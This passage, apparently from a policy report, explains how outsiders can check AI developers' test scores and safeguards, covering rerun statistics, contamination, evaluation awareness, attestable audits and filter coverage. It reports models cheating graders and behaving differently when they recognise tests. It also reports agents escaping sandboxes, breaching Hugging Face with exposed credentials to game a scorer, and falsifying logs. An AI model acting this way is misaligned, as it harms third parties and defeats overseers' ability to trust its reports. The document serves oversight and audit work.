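Repeating a test takes far less compute than repeating a training run. If Heron reads and writes 2,000 tokens for each of 500 questions, the whole test takes about 4×10^17 operations, a sixty-millionth of its training compute. The hard parts are repeating the same test on the same model and deciding what the score means.

### From the reported score to a rerun

The check has four steps:

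1. Establish which checkpoint the developer tested, and with which settings.
2. Obtain the raw outputs and the marking code, and mark the answers again.
3. Rerun a sample of the questions.
4. Give the model new questions that the developer has not seen.

A model's name isn't enough to identify what the developer tested. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, a published report on the model's tests and safeguards, covers two products with identical weights. Fable has extra safeguards against misuse in biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic describes Mythos's safeguards as more permissive in one passage and says it has none in another, so a checker would need to ask which setup produced each score. The setup can greatly change the score. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the previous versions, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Fable 5 passes cybersecurity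 requests to an older model, Opus 4.8, so its score on a cybersecurity test is close to that model's.

The checker should also record the system prompt, the tools available to the model, the limit on its reasoning and the number of attempts per question. Developers themselves get these details wrong. Two days after publishing the Mythos 5 card, Anthropic corrected charts in three sections that named Mythos instead of Fable, and changed the effort setting it had given for another test from "max" to "high". Two weeks later it corrected its description of how it had marked a third test, which included a grading change that the published runs did not use. These look like honest errors, and Anthropic announced the corrections, but an outsider would have needed the run settings and marking code to find the mistakes.

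Marking the original answers again involves no chance, since the answers are fixed, but a different marking rule can still change the score substantially. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) reports that a small language model scored 51.4 per cent on a multiple-choice test with unreadable answers counted as wrong, and 57.4 per cent with them left out. Either rule is defensible if the developer states it and uses it for every model in a comparison.

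Someone also has to read some of the outputs closely. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes runs in which an automatic grader marked Fable 5.2 as cheating on programming tasks. The model's explanations gave numbers that differed from those in its code, but they were so plausible that the grader seemed to be faulty. A checker who read only the explanations would have overruled a correct mark.

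### The statistics of a rerun

Suppose Heron's developer reports that Heron wrote secure code in 62 per cent of tasks, and a checker's rerun gives 55 per cent. Chance affects both scores, because other tasks, or other random choices of words by the model, would have given slightly different results. The standard error measures the typical size of this variation. For two scores p₁ and p₂, each from its own set of n tasks, the standard error of the difference is:

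√[(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / n]

With 500 tasks in each run, the standard error of the gap is 3.1 percentage points, so the seven-point gap is about 2.2 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a gap that large roughly one time in forty. With 100 tasks in each run, the standard error is 7.0 points, so the gap is 1.0 standard errors and would happen by chance almost one time in three.

Rerunning the same tasks gives a stronger test. Much of the variation between separate sets of tasks comes from some sets being harder, and this cancels out if both runs use the same ones. The checker then looks only at the tasks where the result changed. Let b be the share that Heron passed in the developer's run and failed in the rerun, and c the share that went the other way. The gap is b − c, and its standard error is:

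√[(b + c − (b − c)²) / n]

If b is 10 per cent and c is 3 per cent, the gap is still seven points but is much harder to attribute to chance.

| | Standard error | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| 100 tasks, separate sets | 7.0 points | 1.0 |
| 100 tasks, same tasks | 3.5 points | 2.0 |
| 500 tasks, separate sets | 3.1 points | 2.2 |
| 500 tasks, same tasks | 1.6 points | 4.4 |

The formula is only approximate when few answers change. When 13 of 100 results change, an exact calculation puts the probability of a split at least as uneven as 10 to 3 occurring by chance at about 9 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a seven-point gap at the usual 5 per cent level, a checker would need about 200 tasks if both runs used the same ones, or about 770 per run if they used different ones. The paired comparison requires the developer's result for every task, which is another reason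 to demand raw outputs as well as the total.

All these figures are accurate only if the tasks are independent. If 500 questions come in groups of ten about the same piece of text, the model may get a whole group right or wrong, which makes the true standard error larger than the calculated one. Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) found that it could be more than three times as large on popular tests.

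A checker who reruns many tests will also find some large gaps by chance. Out of 200 honestly reported scores, about ten would differ from the rerun by more than two standard errors. The direction of the gaps is often more informative. Honest errors should raise a score about as often as they lower it, so chance alone would make 16 or more of 20 reported scores higher than the reruns only about 0.6 per cent of the time.

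The precision the checker needs depends on the decision. If a rerun of Heron's laboratory-troubleshooting test on 100 questions also gives 34 per cent, the result is more than three standard errors below the 50 per cent threshold, and there is little point in running more questions.

Even a gap that chance can't explain does not show that the developer made up the score.

| Possible cause | How to test for it |
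|---|---|
| Different wording of the prompt | Rerun with the developer's exact prompts |
| Different tools, such as web search or a program that runs code | Rerun with the same tools and versions |
| More computation for each answer | Compare the length of the reasoning in both sets of transcripts |
| Several attempts, with only the best one counted | Count the attempts in the job logs |
| Different marking | Mark both sets of answers with the same code |
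| Different checkpoint | Compare the hashes of the weights |

If the test gives 62 per cent again with the developer's own settings, the reported figure was accurate but the description of the test was incomplete. If the score still differs and the hashes match, the developer needs to explain the difference.

### When an accurate score misleads

In April 2025 Meta released the model Llama 4 Maverick and advertised its second place on LMArena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. LMArena had ranked a different version, which Meta disclosed in small print it had optimized "for conversationality". The released version ranked about thirtieth when LMArena added it.

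LMArena changed its rules and said Meta should have made the difference between the tested and released versions clearer. Meta replied that it experimented with many custom variants, and that this one was optimized for chat and also did well on LMArena. Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led generative AI at Meta, denied a separate rumour that the company had trained its models on test questions. In January 2026 Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, told the *Financial Times* that the team had used different models for different tests to improve its results. Rerunning the test on the same version would have confirmed the advertised score, so only a comparison with the released weights could have revealed the problem. Outsiders could make that comparison because Meta publishes its weights, but for a model like Heron they would need help from the developer or a regulator.

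A mismatch can also make a model look safer than it is, if it scores low on dangerous abilities only because it refuses to answer. This is why Anthropic tests some abilities on a "helpful-only" version without safeguards. A checker should therefore expect tests of what customers will experience to use the released version, and tests of underlying ability to use the version with the fewest restrictions.

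**Contamination** means that test questions, or close copies of them, were in the training data, so the model's answers may be partly memorized. A rerun on the same questions can't detect this, because memorization affects both runs. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), Zhang and colleagues looked for contamination by writing over a thousand new school arithmetic problems to match the style and difficulty of a well-known public test. Some models scored up to eight percentage points lower on the new problems, though many of the best models scored almost the same on both sets. Difficulty is hard to match, and a lower score could simply mean that the new problems are harder. A checker can reduce this doubt by giving both sets to older models whose training data can't have included either.

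A model with web access can also find answers during the test. Anthropic publishes a blocklist for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions, so a checker can rerun the test with the same restrictions.

**Weak elicitation** is a greater concern in tests of dangerous abilities, where developers prefer low scores. Elicitation means drawing out what a model can do, with better prompts, suitable tools, more attempts or extra training. Suppose Heron scored 34 per cent with one attempt per question. A novice trying to culture a pathogen can ask each question twice. If every question were equally hard and the attempts were independent, Heron would then give at least one right answer to 56 per cent of the questions, which is above the 50 per cent threshold. The real gain would be smaller, because a model fails some questions every time, and it would help only users who can recognise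 a right answer.

The checker has to try to raise a reported score, because no record shows how high it could have been with more effort. Seth and Sankarapu cite joint work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deceptive behaviour, as evidence that closer access helps outsiders draw out more of a model's abilities. A checker who raises Heron's score from 34 to 52 per cent in a week has refuted the claim that Heron is below the threshold. If the checker fails to raise it, that is only weak evidence for the claim, unless they had the skills, time and computing power that a determined user would have.

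**Selective reporting** can produce a gap like the one between 62 and 55 per cent even when every answer is marked correctly. Suppose a developer has ten versions of a model, all of which would score 55 per cent in the long run, and tests each on a different set of 100 questions. The scores will vary by about five points, and the best of the ten will be nearly 63 per cent on average. If the developer reports only that score, a rerun will probably come out near 55. With 500 questions per version, the best would average only about 58 per cent. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta had privately tested 27 variants on LMArena before releasing Llama 4. LMArena disputed parts of the study and pointed out that any developer could test several variants.

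Sometimes a developer reports an unwelcome score but gives reasons to disregard it. The helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 scored in the range for a higher risk tier on a test of running influence campaigns. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test appeared saturated, meaning so easy that it no longer distinguished between strong models, and because it used simulated targets instead of people. Both reasons may be good, and Anthropic disclosed the score. But it could have given the second reason before the test, so a checker should ask whether it did, and whether it would also have called a low score inconclusive.

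Letting the checker choose some of the tests remedies several of these problems. Brundage and colleagues argue that auditors should set their own measures and criteria, and protect them from gaming. Test questions are no longer new if the developer sees them in advance or keeps them after the first audit.

### What outside testers could not test

External evaluators have acknowledged that they can carry out little of this procedure. Before the release of Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) had ten business days of API access, with the model's reasoning visible. It ran a few tests of its own, but based its assessment mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. Anthropic then wrote in its system card that METR's external testing was consistent with its own assessment of the model's ability to do AI research. The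 two assessments did agree, but much of that agreement comes from both organizations using the same data.

METR (2026) published a short summary of observations, dating from 23 September, on an early snapshot of Mythos 5.2. Anthropic released the model on 9 November, and changes in the intervening 47 days could have made it better or worse at the tasks. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR signed off on the final text. METR also refers readers to a later assessment based on much more internal information, so an outside group can obtain more than the short summary reflects.

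Some tests never take place. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, reported that Anthropic had never before bypassed the institute, a government body that tests frontier models. Testing in the UK is voluntary, and a missing report is not by itself evidence that the model is dangerous or safe.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) objects instead to the timing of outside tests. Outsiders have often tested only the final checkpoint, shortly before release, when the company may already have been using the model internally for months. Apollo argues that such tests could not have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face breach, because that behaviour arose much earlier in development. Apollo wants outside evaluators to have the same access as employees and is trying to become such an evaluator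 itself, so it stands to gain from its proposal. The proposal conflicts with a simple rule of testing what the developer released. A checker needs the final checkpoint to confirm the product's scores, and earlier checkpoints to confirm claims about risks inside the company.

### When the model recognises the test

All of the above assumes that a model behaves in tests as it does in ordinary use. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, undermines that assumption. A test scenario may be unusually tidy or include a chance to misbehave that rarely arises in real work, and newer models detect such signs more often.

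The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in one set of the institute's tests, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 per cent of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Such an evaluation tests whether a model behaves as its developer intends. Anthropic's figure for the finished model is 43 per cent, but it measures something narrower. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) explains Anthropic's method. An investigator uses tools that read the model's internal computations, and a second model then scores each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the readings connect awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made.

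| Model | Audit transcripts in which test awareness shaped a choice |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

These percentages measure how often awareness mattered, but not whether it made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. cheema criticises Anthropic for giving almost no estimate of the effect's direction or size. An outsider also can't reproduce the percentages without the model's weights, which the European Commission could ask for.

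A regulator can at least work out a worst case. Let r be the rate of bad behaviour in the tests and a the share of tests in which the model knew it was in one. If the model behaved perfectly in all of those, all the bad behaviour came from the rest, so the rate when the model doesn't recognise a test is at most:

r / (1 − a)

Suppose a developer reports bad behaviour in 2 per cent of tests. If the model was aware of being tested in 43 per cent of them, the rate of bad behaviour in the others can't exceed 3.5 per cent. If it was aware in 96 per cent, the limit is 50 per cent, and the regulator learns very little from the reported 2 per cent. The true rate may be far below either limit. The calculation assumes that the tests without awareness resemble ordinary use, and that the measure of awareness missed no cases. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that evaluation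 awareness may be more common than the company believes.

A more direct approach is to change what the model is told and see whether its behaviour changes. peralice added one line to a programming task, saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34 to 7 per cent. For Fable 5.1, the same line made almost no difference, with rates of 57 and 53 per cent. The experiment took a couple of days and used one artificial task, and peralice calls the results very tentative. But the experiment is quick to run, and a regulator could require developers to repeat it across many tasks and report the rates with and without the added line. Developers with access to the weights can go further by suppressing the internal signals associated with recognising a test, as Anthropic did for Mythos 5.

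Experiments of this kind could help explain why newer models did better. Anthropic and AISI disagree about the reason, though both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The newer models may have improved through training, or they may have recognised the tests. Either would raise their scores, so repeating the same tests won't show which happened.

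A model's awareness that it is being tested weakens good results much more than bad ones. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation run by AISI, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the evaluation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in simulations (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). The model often reasoned that its targets were part of the test, but its reasons were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model reasons that nothing is real. A developer that dismisses a bad result because "the model knew it was a simulation" should have to show that the model could reliably tell simulations from reality.

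Testers often read a model's written reasoning to learn whether it is aware of being tested, but this source may be becoming less reliable. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that in AISI's pre-release tests, many of the properties that let people oversee models had weakened, some faster than the institute had expected. A regulator that finds no mention of testing in a transcript therefore shouldn't conclude that the model was unaware of it. Possible awareness is a further reason to discount claims that a dangerous property is absent, in addition to the difficulties described earlier.

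### Proving a result without revealing the model or the test

A rerun normally requires one side to trust the other. Either the developer hands over the weights, or the checker hands over the questions and hopes that the developer runs them on the right model. Schnabl and colleagues designed Attestable Audits to avoid this choice by using a trusted execution environment. This is a sealed part of a computer that encrypts its memory, so that even the computer's owner can't read or alter what runs inside. The procedure works as follows:

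1. The auditor and the regulator agree on the test questions and the marking code.
2. The sealed environment starts from published software, and the chip signs a statement of exactly what it started, as in attested training.
3. The developer checks the signature and sends the weights in encrypted form. The auditor does the same with the questions and code. Only the sealed environment can decrypt them.
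4. The environment runs the test and produces a single overall score.
5. It signs a certificate that ties hashes of the model, the questions and the code to that score, and publishes the certificate in a public log.

The auditor tests the model without seeing its weights or showing the developer the questions. If the developer also serves the model from a sealed environment, the environment can compare the model's hash with the log and sign each answer, which proves to users that the answer came from the tested model. With this system, anyone could have noticed that the Maverick model on LMArena was different from the one Meta released.

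Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype in a sealed environment on Amazon's servers, using a version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. The environment had little memory and worked only with ordinary processors (CPUs), not the graphics chips (GPUs) that usually run AI models, so they compressed the model by storing each parameter in 4 bits. They sent it 500 prompts from each of three tests, which covered general knowledge, summarization and toxic conversation.

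| | Sealed environment on CPU | Ordinary CPU | Ordinary GPU, uncompressed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| General-knowledge score | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |

The headline cost figure of 21.7 times compares the ordinary CPU with the GPU. The sealed environment costs 2.2 times as much as the ordinary CPU, so it costs about 48 times as much as the GPU. The sum is still modest, since a test that needs 500,000 tokens would cost $29 instead of 60 cents. Time is more of a problem, because the same test would take about three days instead of 41 minutes, and tests in which a model works on a computer for hours can use many millions of tokens.

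Schnabl and colleagues expect that GPUs with the same protection could reduce the extra cost to about five times. At the time, this protection did not extend across several GPUs, which a frontier model needs just to hold its weights. Nvidia has since introduced chips that also encrypt the connections between GPUs, which should in principle remove that obstacle.

The certificate proves only that particular code gave a particular score to a particular file of weights, not that the questions were good, that the auditor tried hard enough to draw out the model's abilities, or that the model behaved as it would in ordinary use. If the developer had to compress the model to fit, the certificate covers the compressed version, which in the prototype scored seven points lower than the original. Because the test releases only the overall score, nobody can check the answers for signs of faulty marking.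 Both sides must also trust the hardware's maker, despite the security flaws mentioned earlier. Running the test on hardware from several makers would make a false result less likely, but a flaw in any one maker's hardware could then leak the weights or the questions.

Zero-knowledge proofs would let people check a reported result without trusting the hardware that produced it. The developer publishes a commitment to the weights, which works like a hash, and runs the model on a question. It then computes a mathematical proof that the committed weights produced that answer. Anyone can check the proof quickly, and it reveals nothing about the weights. Unlike a certificate, the proof remains sound even if someone has broken into the computer that made it.

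Producing the proof takes an enormous amount of computation. Schnabl and colleagues call an earlier system of this type orders of magnitude slower than theirs. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) reported a large improvement, with a proof for one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters taking under 15 minutes on a GPU. At that speed, proofs for 500 questions would take about five days. Heron is 15 times as large, so if the time grew in proportion, its proofs would take about 80 days on one GPU, or less than a day on 100. Proofs for long answers and for tests that involve other software would take much longer. Like a certificate, a proof covers only the computation and not the quality of the test.

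The European Commission needs either method less than a private auditor does, because it can demand the weights and run the test itself. An auditor whose contract allows only API access could use a certificate to determine whether the developer ran the right model.

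## Checking that safeguards exist and are followed

Besides test scores, developers document safeguards such as filters, monitors and rules about who may approve a release. Someone has to check these by looking at the company's live systems and at what its staff did, because even accurate test scores don't show whether a model is protected in use.

### Four questions about one filter

Heron's Model Report claims that "a filter screens every request for biological-weapons content". The checker has to verify separately that the filter exists, that it screens every request, and that it catches the content it is meant to catch, because a filter can exist and cover only half the traffic, or cover all of it and catch almost nothing.

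| Question | Evidence | What would count against the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Does the filter exist? | Settings on the production servers, which handle customers' requests | A filter that is off, or that records requests without blocking any |
| Does it cover every product and internal use? | A list of all the routes to the model, matched with the filter's log | One route with no entries in the log |
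| Does it work? | Tests by outsiders with their own prompts | More misses than the developer reported |
| Do staff follow the procedure? | Release checklists, escalation records, interviews | Alerts that nobody handled as the procedure requires |

A design document shows only what someone planned to build. To find out whether a safety filter exists, the checker should watch an engineer open the settings on the production servers, and note the filter's version and the score at which it blocks a request. The checker can then send a harmless phrase that both sides agree the filter will flag, and look for it in the log. Brundage and colleagues would let auditors switch such filters on and off even in a short audit. The filter has no effect if the same prompts get the same treatment with it on and off.

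Checking a filter's coverage mostly means counting requests. Suppose the gateway, the software that receives customer requests, logged 3 billion requests in September and the filter logged 2.94 billion. Software can compare the two logs in full, so sampling is unnecessary. Of the 60 million requests without a filter entry, 45 million might come from staff tools and 14 million from a partner's preview version. The last million might have arrived one afternoon when the filter was overloaded and the gateway let requests through unfiltered. Any one of these gaps would make the claim that the filter covers "every request" false, though the developer may have a good reason for exempting staff tools.

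The gateway's log also has gaps, because training runs, test runs and copies on a partner's machines may bypass it. The checker can look for these gaps by comparing Heron's total output with the output accounted for in the log. If the servers running Heron produced 6 trillion tokens in September and the logged requests account for 5.1 trillion, the log does not account for 15 per cent of the output.

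To find out whether the filter works, outsiders should write their own test prompts and keep them secret. If they send 300 dangerous requests and the filter blocks 285, it catches 95 per cent, with a margin of error from about 92 to 97 per cent. They also need to send harmless requests to measure false alarms. If the filter wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of these, and one request in 100,000 is dangerous, then among September's 3 billion requests it would miss about 1,500 dangerous ones and flag about 3 million harmless ones. Fewer than one alert in a hundred would concern a dangerous request. The real number of misses is probably higher, because people who want to misuse a model can keep trying, and testing with a fixed list of prompts doesn't measure how often they would eventually succeed.

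Those 3 million alerts a month help answer the fourth question. Suppose the developer's procedure requires a trained reviewer to read every alert. A reviewer who handles 200 a day for 22 working days gets through 4,400 a month, so the developer would need almost 700 reviewers. If it employs 20, the checker knows without opening any records that staff can't be following the procedure.

If the numbers are plausible, the checker can take a sample of serious alerts and follow each one to the end through the escalation records, which should show who received it, when, what they decided, and whether the procedure allowed that decision. For release checklists, the checker can start with the dates, because a signature from the day after the release refutes the claim that someone approved it in advance.

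Interviews help show whether the paperwork matches what staff do. A checker might ask an on-call engineer, without a manager present, how they would handle a serious alert at three in the morning, and compare the answer with the written plan. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes a stricter form of questioning for research work. Auditors would choose an experiment or software change and question the people responsible for it, who would have to answer without AI assistance. If nobody understood the work well enough, the work would stop until someone did. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes at least 75 per cent of their new code, so people may well sign off on work they could not explain. However, staff can rehearse for interviews, and a good explanation of a procedure doesn't prove that anyone followed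 it.

### Models outside the audit

An auditor can answer all four questions correctly for a developer's best-known product and still miss most of the risk. Brundage and colleagues call this **portfolio blindness**. A frontier developer runs many models, including saved checkpoints, research prototypes, previews for partners, versions adapted for single customers, and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. An accurate, favourable finding about the best-known product can therefore mislead readers who apply it to the whole company.

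Safeguards that work separately may fail in combination. For example, a model that refuses dangerous requests in a chat may help with a dangerous task when software splits it into harmless-looking steps. A company may also protect its public service well but leave its stored weights poorly secured. A thief who copied the weights could run the model without any of the filters the auditor had tested.

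Internal models deserve particular attention because developers are the first to use their most capable models. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues report in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that Anthropic had used Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities, for at least six weeks before announcing it. The EU's Model Report and California's transparency report are both due around release, so a prototype that stays inside the company may have neither. However, the confidential summaries that large developers send to California do cover internal use.

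The remedy is an inventory of every model the company can run. The checker shouldn't rely on the developer's list alone, and can compare it with the weights in storage, the jobs running on the company's chips, the list of staff with access, and contracts with partners. For Heron, the result might look like this:

| Version | Users | Filter | Does software monitor its reasoning and actions? | Can it run code? |
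|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public release | Customers | On | Yes | In a sealed environment |
| Preview | One partner company | On, but blocks less | Only the partner could | Yes |
| Version without refusals | Safety testers | Off | Yes | In a sealed environment |
| Research prototype | 40 researchers | Off | No | Yes, with a connection to internal servers |

An audit of the public release would not cover the prototype, which has the fewest users and the fewest safeguards. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) recommends that a company's own auditors set priorities by risk instead of visiting each department in turn. An outside checker using the same rule would start with the prototype.

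The compute accounting described earlier can also reveal versions missing from the list. Brundage and colleagues point out that a company unable to account for its computing may not fully understand what it is doing, or may be trying to mislead the auditor.

Even a developer that urgently needs a complete list of its models can miss one. In July 2026, OpenAI decided to shut down a whole family of research models. By 23 July, staff had reported that all work with the models had stopped and that the weights were locked away. On 29 July, OpenAI found another checkpoint still in use and shut it down too. It later disclosed this in a technical report.

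### The breach of Hugging Face

OpenAI shut those models down because AI agents running on one of them had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is a model that works through a task on its own with software tools. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which each agent must exploit a known security flaw in a program and prove it by retrieving a hidden piece of text called a flag.

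OpenAI ran the agents in sandboxes, sealed environments intended to keep them off the internet and apart from one another. It switched off the filters its products use to block dangerous hacking, to measure the models' full abilities. Agents could still install software through a package server inside OpenAI's network.

Some of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and that 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed with one another came from this group. Agents that couldn't solve their task looked for ways to cheat. They used the package server to post messages to one another, and from 8 July they also used it to reach the internet. Between 11 and 13 July, they used credentials that people had accidentally exposed online to get into Hugging Face's systems, where they ran their own code on 41 server processes and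 downloaded four private code repositories.

Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without help, days before OpenAI realised that its agents were responsible, as KQED reported. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI made the connection on 20 July. OpenAI's technical report also contains a series of earlier warnings:

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI's staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
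| About 26 May | An agent using a message board and reaching the internet against the rules | The report mentions no response |
| 27 June | An alert about scanning inside the research network, which they traced to ExploitGym and the message board | On-call staff advised that the test could continue |
| 5 July | A crashed package server, over which agents had gained administrator control | Rebuilt the server and withdrew credentials; testing resumed on 7 July |
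| 19 July | An alert about unusual activity on the package server | Stopped ExploitGym and, the next day, contacted Hugging Face |

The people who handled the June alert knew about the message board. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents still didn't recognise its significance on 5 and 6 July. The company acknowledges that some early signals could have prompted a faster response, but attributes the breach to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events".

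### The outside investigation

OpenAI invited METR to examine the agents' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe the terms unusually openly. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, another AI safety organization. They planned two days at OpenAI's offices at the end of July, and OpenAI invited them back for two days on each of two occasions in August. They took no payment, but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. They and OpenAI agreed on seven questions:

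1. Which models took part, and did OpenAI intend them for release?
2. What instructions had the agents received?
3. What did the agents do, and in what order?
4. What was their reasoning, and how did it change?
5. Did they try to conceal their actions?
6. Did they work together, and how?
7. Did the nature of the test contribute to the behaviour?

OpenAI asked for the last question. The agreement did not cover how well the safeguards worked, how far the intrusion went, how the behaviour arose in training, or whether OpenAI's planned repairs would work. It covered only 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the events of May and a later attack by agents on OpenAI's own systems.

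The investigators couldn't run the research model that had caused most of the damage. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model, and that even its own researchers couldn't use it. The investigators also couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves, but they could ask for data and speak to staff, and they interviewed nine researchers in some depth.

The investigators were free to publish the scope and terms of their work, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information. OpenAI limited them to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in their private report, and cut some details of how it had trained the research model. The investigators state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what the report notes. They also admit that, while drafting, they worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in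 future, and that this affected some of their decisions, but they stand by their findings.

Within those limits, the investigators found that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack. Roughly 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on the research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells. The agents' instructions allowed them to exploit only one specified flaw, and their reasoning showed that they knew Hugging Face was off limits. Most seem to have attacked it to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick the scorer into passing them.

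The investigators also tested whether their evidence was complete. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they objected to the gaps, it supplied 1,196 more, some of which overlapped with the first set. The investigators then drew 100 messages at random from the board and searched the transcripts for the action that had produced each one. They estimated from this that the agents in their collection accounted for well over 95 per cent of the board's activity. A checker can use the same method wherever two records of the same events exist.

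In more than 7 per cent of the transcripts, an agent had made the record show one command while a different one ran, or had otherwise falsified a tool's output. All the cases the investigators found were small, obvious experiments, but they couldn't rule out less obvious ones. OpenAI claims in its technical report that no attempt it observed altered the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless OpenAI was referring to different logs. Anyone sampling agents' logs to check a safeguard should therefore compare some entries with records that the agents couldn't access.

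Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol read most of them, although copies of that model had taken part in the attack. The model made errors that the investigators didn't notice for some time, and it tended to accept the agents' own view of their actions.

METR wants broader access in future. According to The Decoder, it says a thorough investigation requires staff interviews, complete transcripts or test environments, the ability to run every model involved, and searches of the training data for similar behaviour. Of these, METR fully obtained only the interviews at OpenAI.

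The limits matter most for OpenAI's claims about its safeguards. In its technical report, OpenAI says the software and instructions it uses in its products can make models over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure. It also says the monitoring system it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. The investigators did not check either claim. OpenAI hired the security company CrowdStrike to validate "key findings", but doesn't say whether these two were among them. The monitoring claim is easy to make in hindsight, because OpenAI improved its searches after learning what to look for. An outsider could test it fairly by running the monitor on incidents its designers had not seen.

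### Whether an earlier check could have shown the risk

OpenAI already had a Preparedness Framework, its published policy on dangerous capabilities, and a plan for responding to AI safety incidents. A careful reader could have found a weakness in the April 2025 version of the framework, which required safeguards before deployment for models with "High" capability and required them during development only at the next level, "Critical". But the reader couldn't have learned from this that anything was wrong in the sandboxes, and better scores or a more accurate compute figure wouldn't have revealed it either.

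An inventory of models would have been more useful. An inspector listing models and safeguards in May or June could have found a very persistent research model taking hacking tests with its filters off, with little monitoring and a connection to a shared server. OpenAI says it had mostly monitored models' reasoning when staff used them to write code, rather than during research runs. The inspector could have reported that nobody was watching closely enough to notice an attack, even though they could not have predicted the one on Hugging Face. ExploitGym had estimated that 30 to 40 per cent of its target programs could not be exploited as intended, which gave the agents a reason to cheat.

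The escalation records might have shown the problem even more clearly, but an inspector would have had very little time to act on them. An inspector who reviewed the June alert would have read that agents were communicating across sandboxes and that the test was still running. The agents returned to the internet on 8 July, only 11 days after that alert, so an annual audit would almost certainly have come too early or too late.

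Other companies probably had the same problem as OpenAI. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts days later, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

### Accusations that OpenAI broke its promises

California opened a formal investigation in August 2026 and subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). Johnson (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* that the state sued on 16 November, accusing the company of stonewalling its investigations.

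The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public it ran such tests under strict control and constant oversight, while it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", whereas OpenAI describes a rare combination of events. No court has ruled on the allegations. The title page cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, both much older than SB 53. The state could use discovery to obtain logs and internal messages, then compare the alleged assurances with what staff knew in May and June.

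An earlier accusation did concern SB 53: in February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken its own framework by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI had rated the model's cybersecurity risk as high. Fortune (2026) reported that, at that level, the framework called for special safeguards against a model deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI didn't appear to have put them in place before the release.

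OpenAI denied breaking the law. It said the group had misread the framework, though it conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". In its view, the extra safeguards were necessary only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" an ability to act autonomously over long periods, and it had explained this in the model's safety report. The state would not confirm or deny an investigation, and no penalty or ruling had become public by early December.

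Inspecting the servers could show which safeguards OpenAI was using, but not what the framework meant. To determine its meaning, a checker would need earlier drafts of the framework and the records of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, the internal committee that assesses whether safeguards are adequate. OpenAI's explanation would be convincing if the group's members had read the rule the same way before GPT-5.3-Codex was considered for release. If the narrower reading first appeared when the release depended on it, the explanation would look more like a change to the rule.

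### What staff can report, and at what risk

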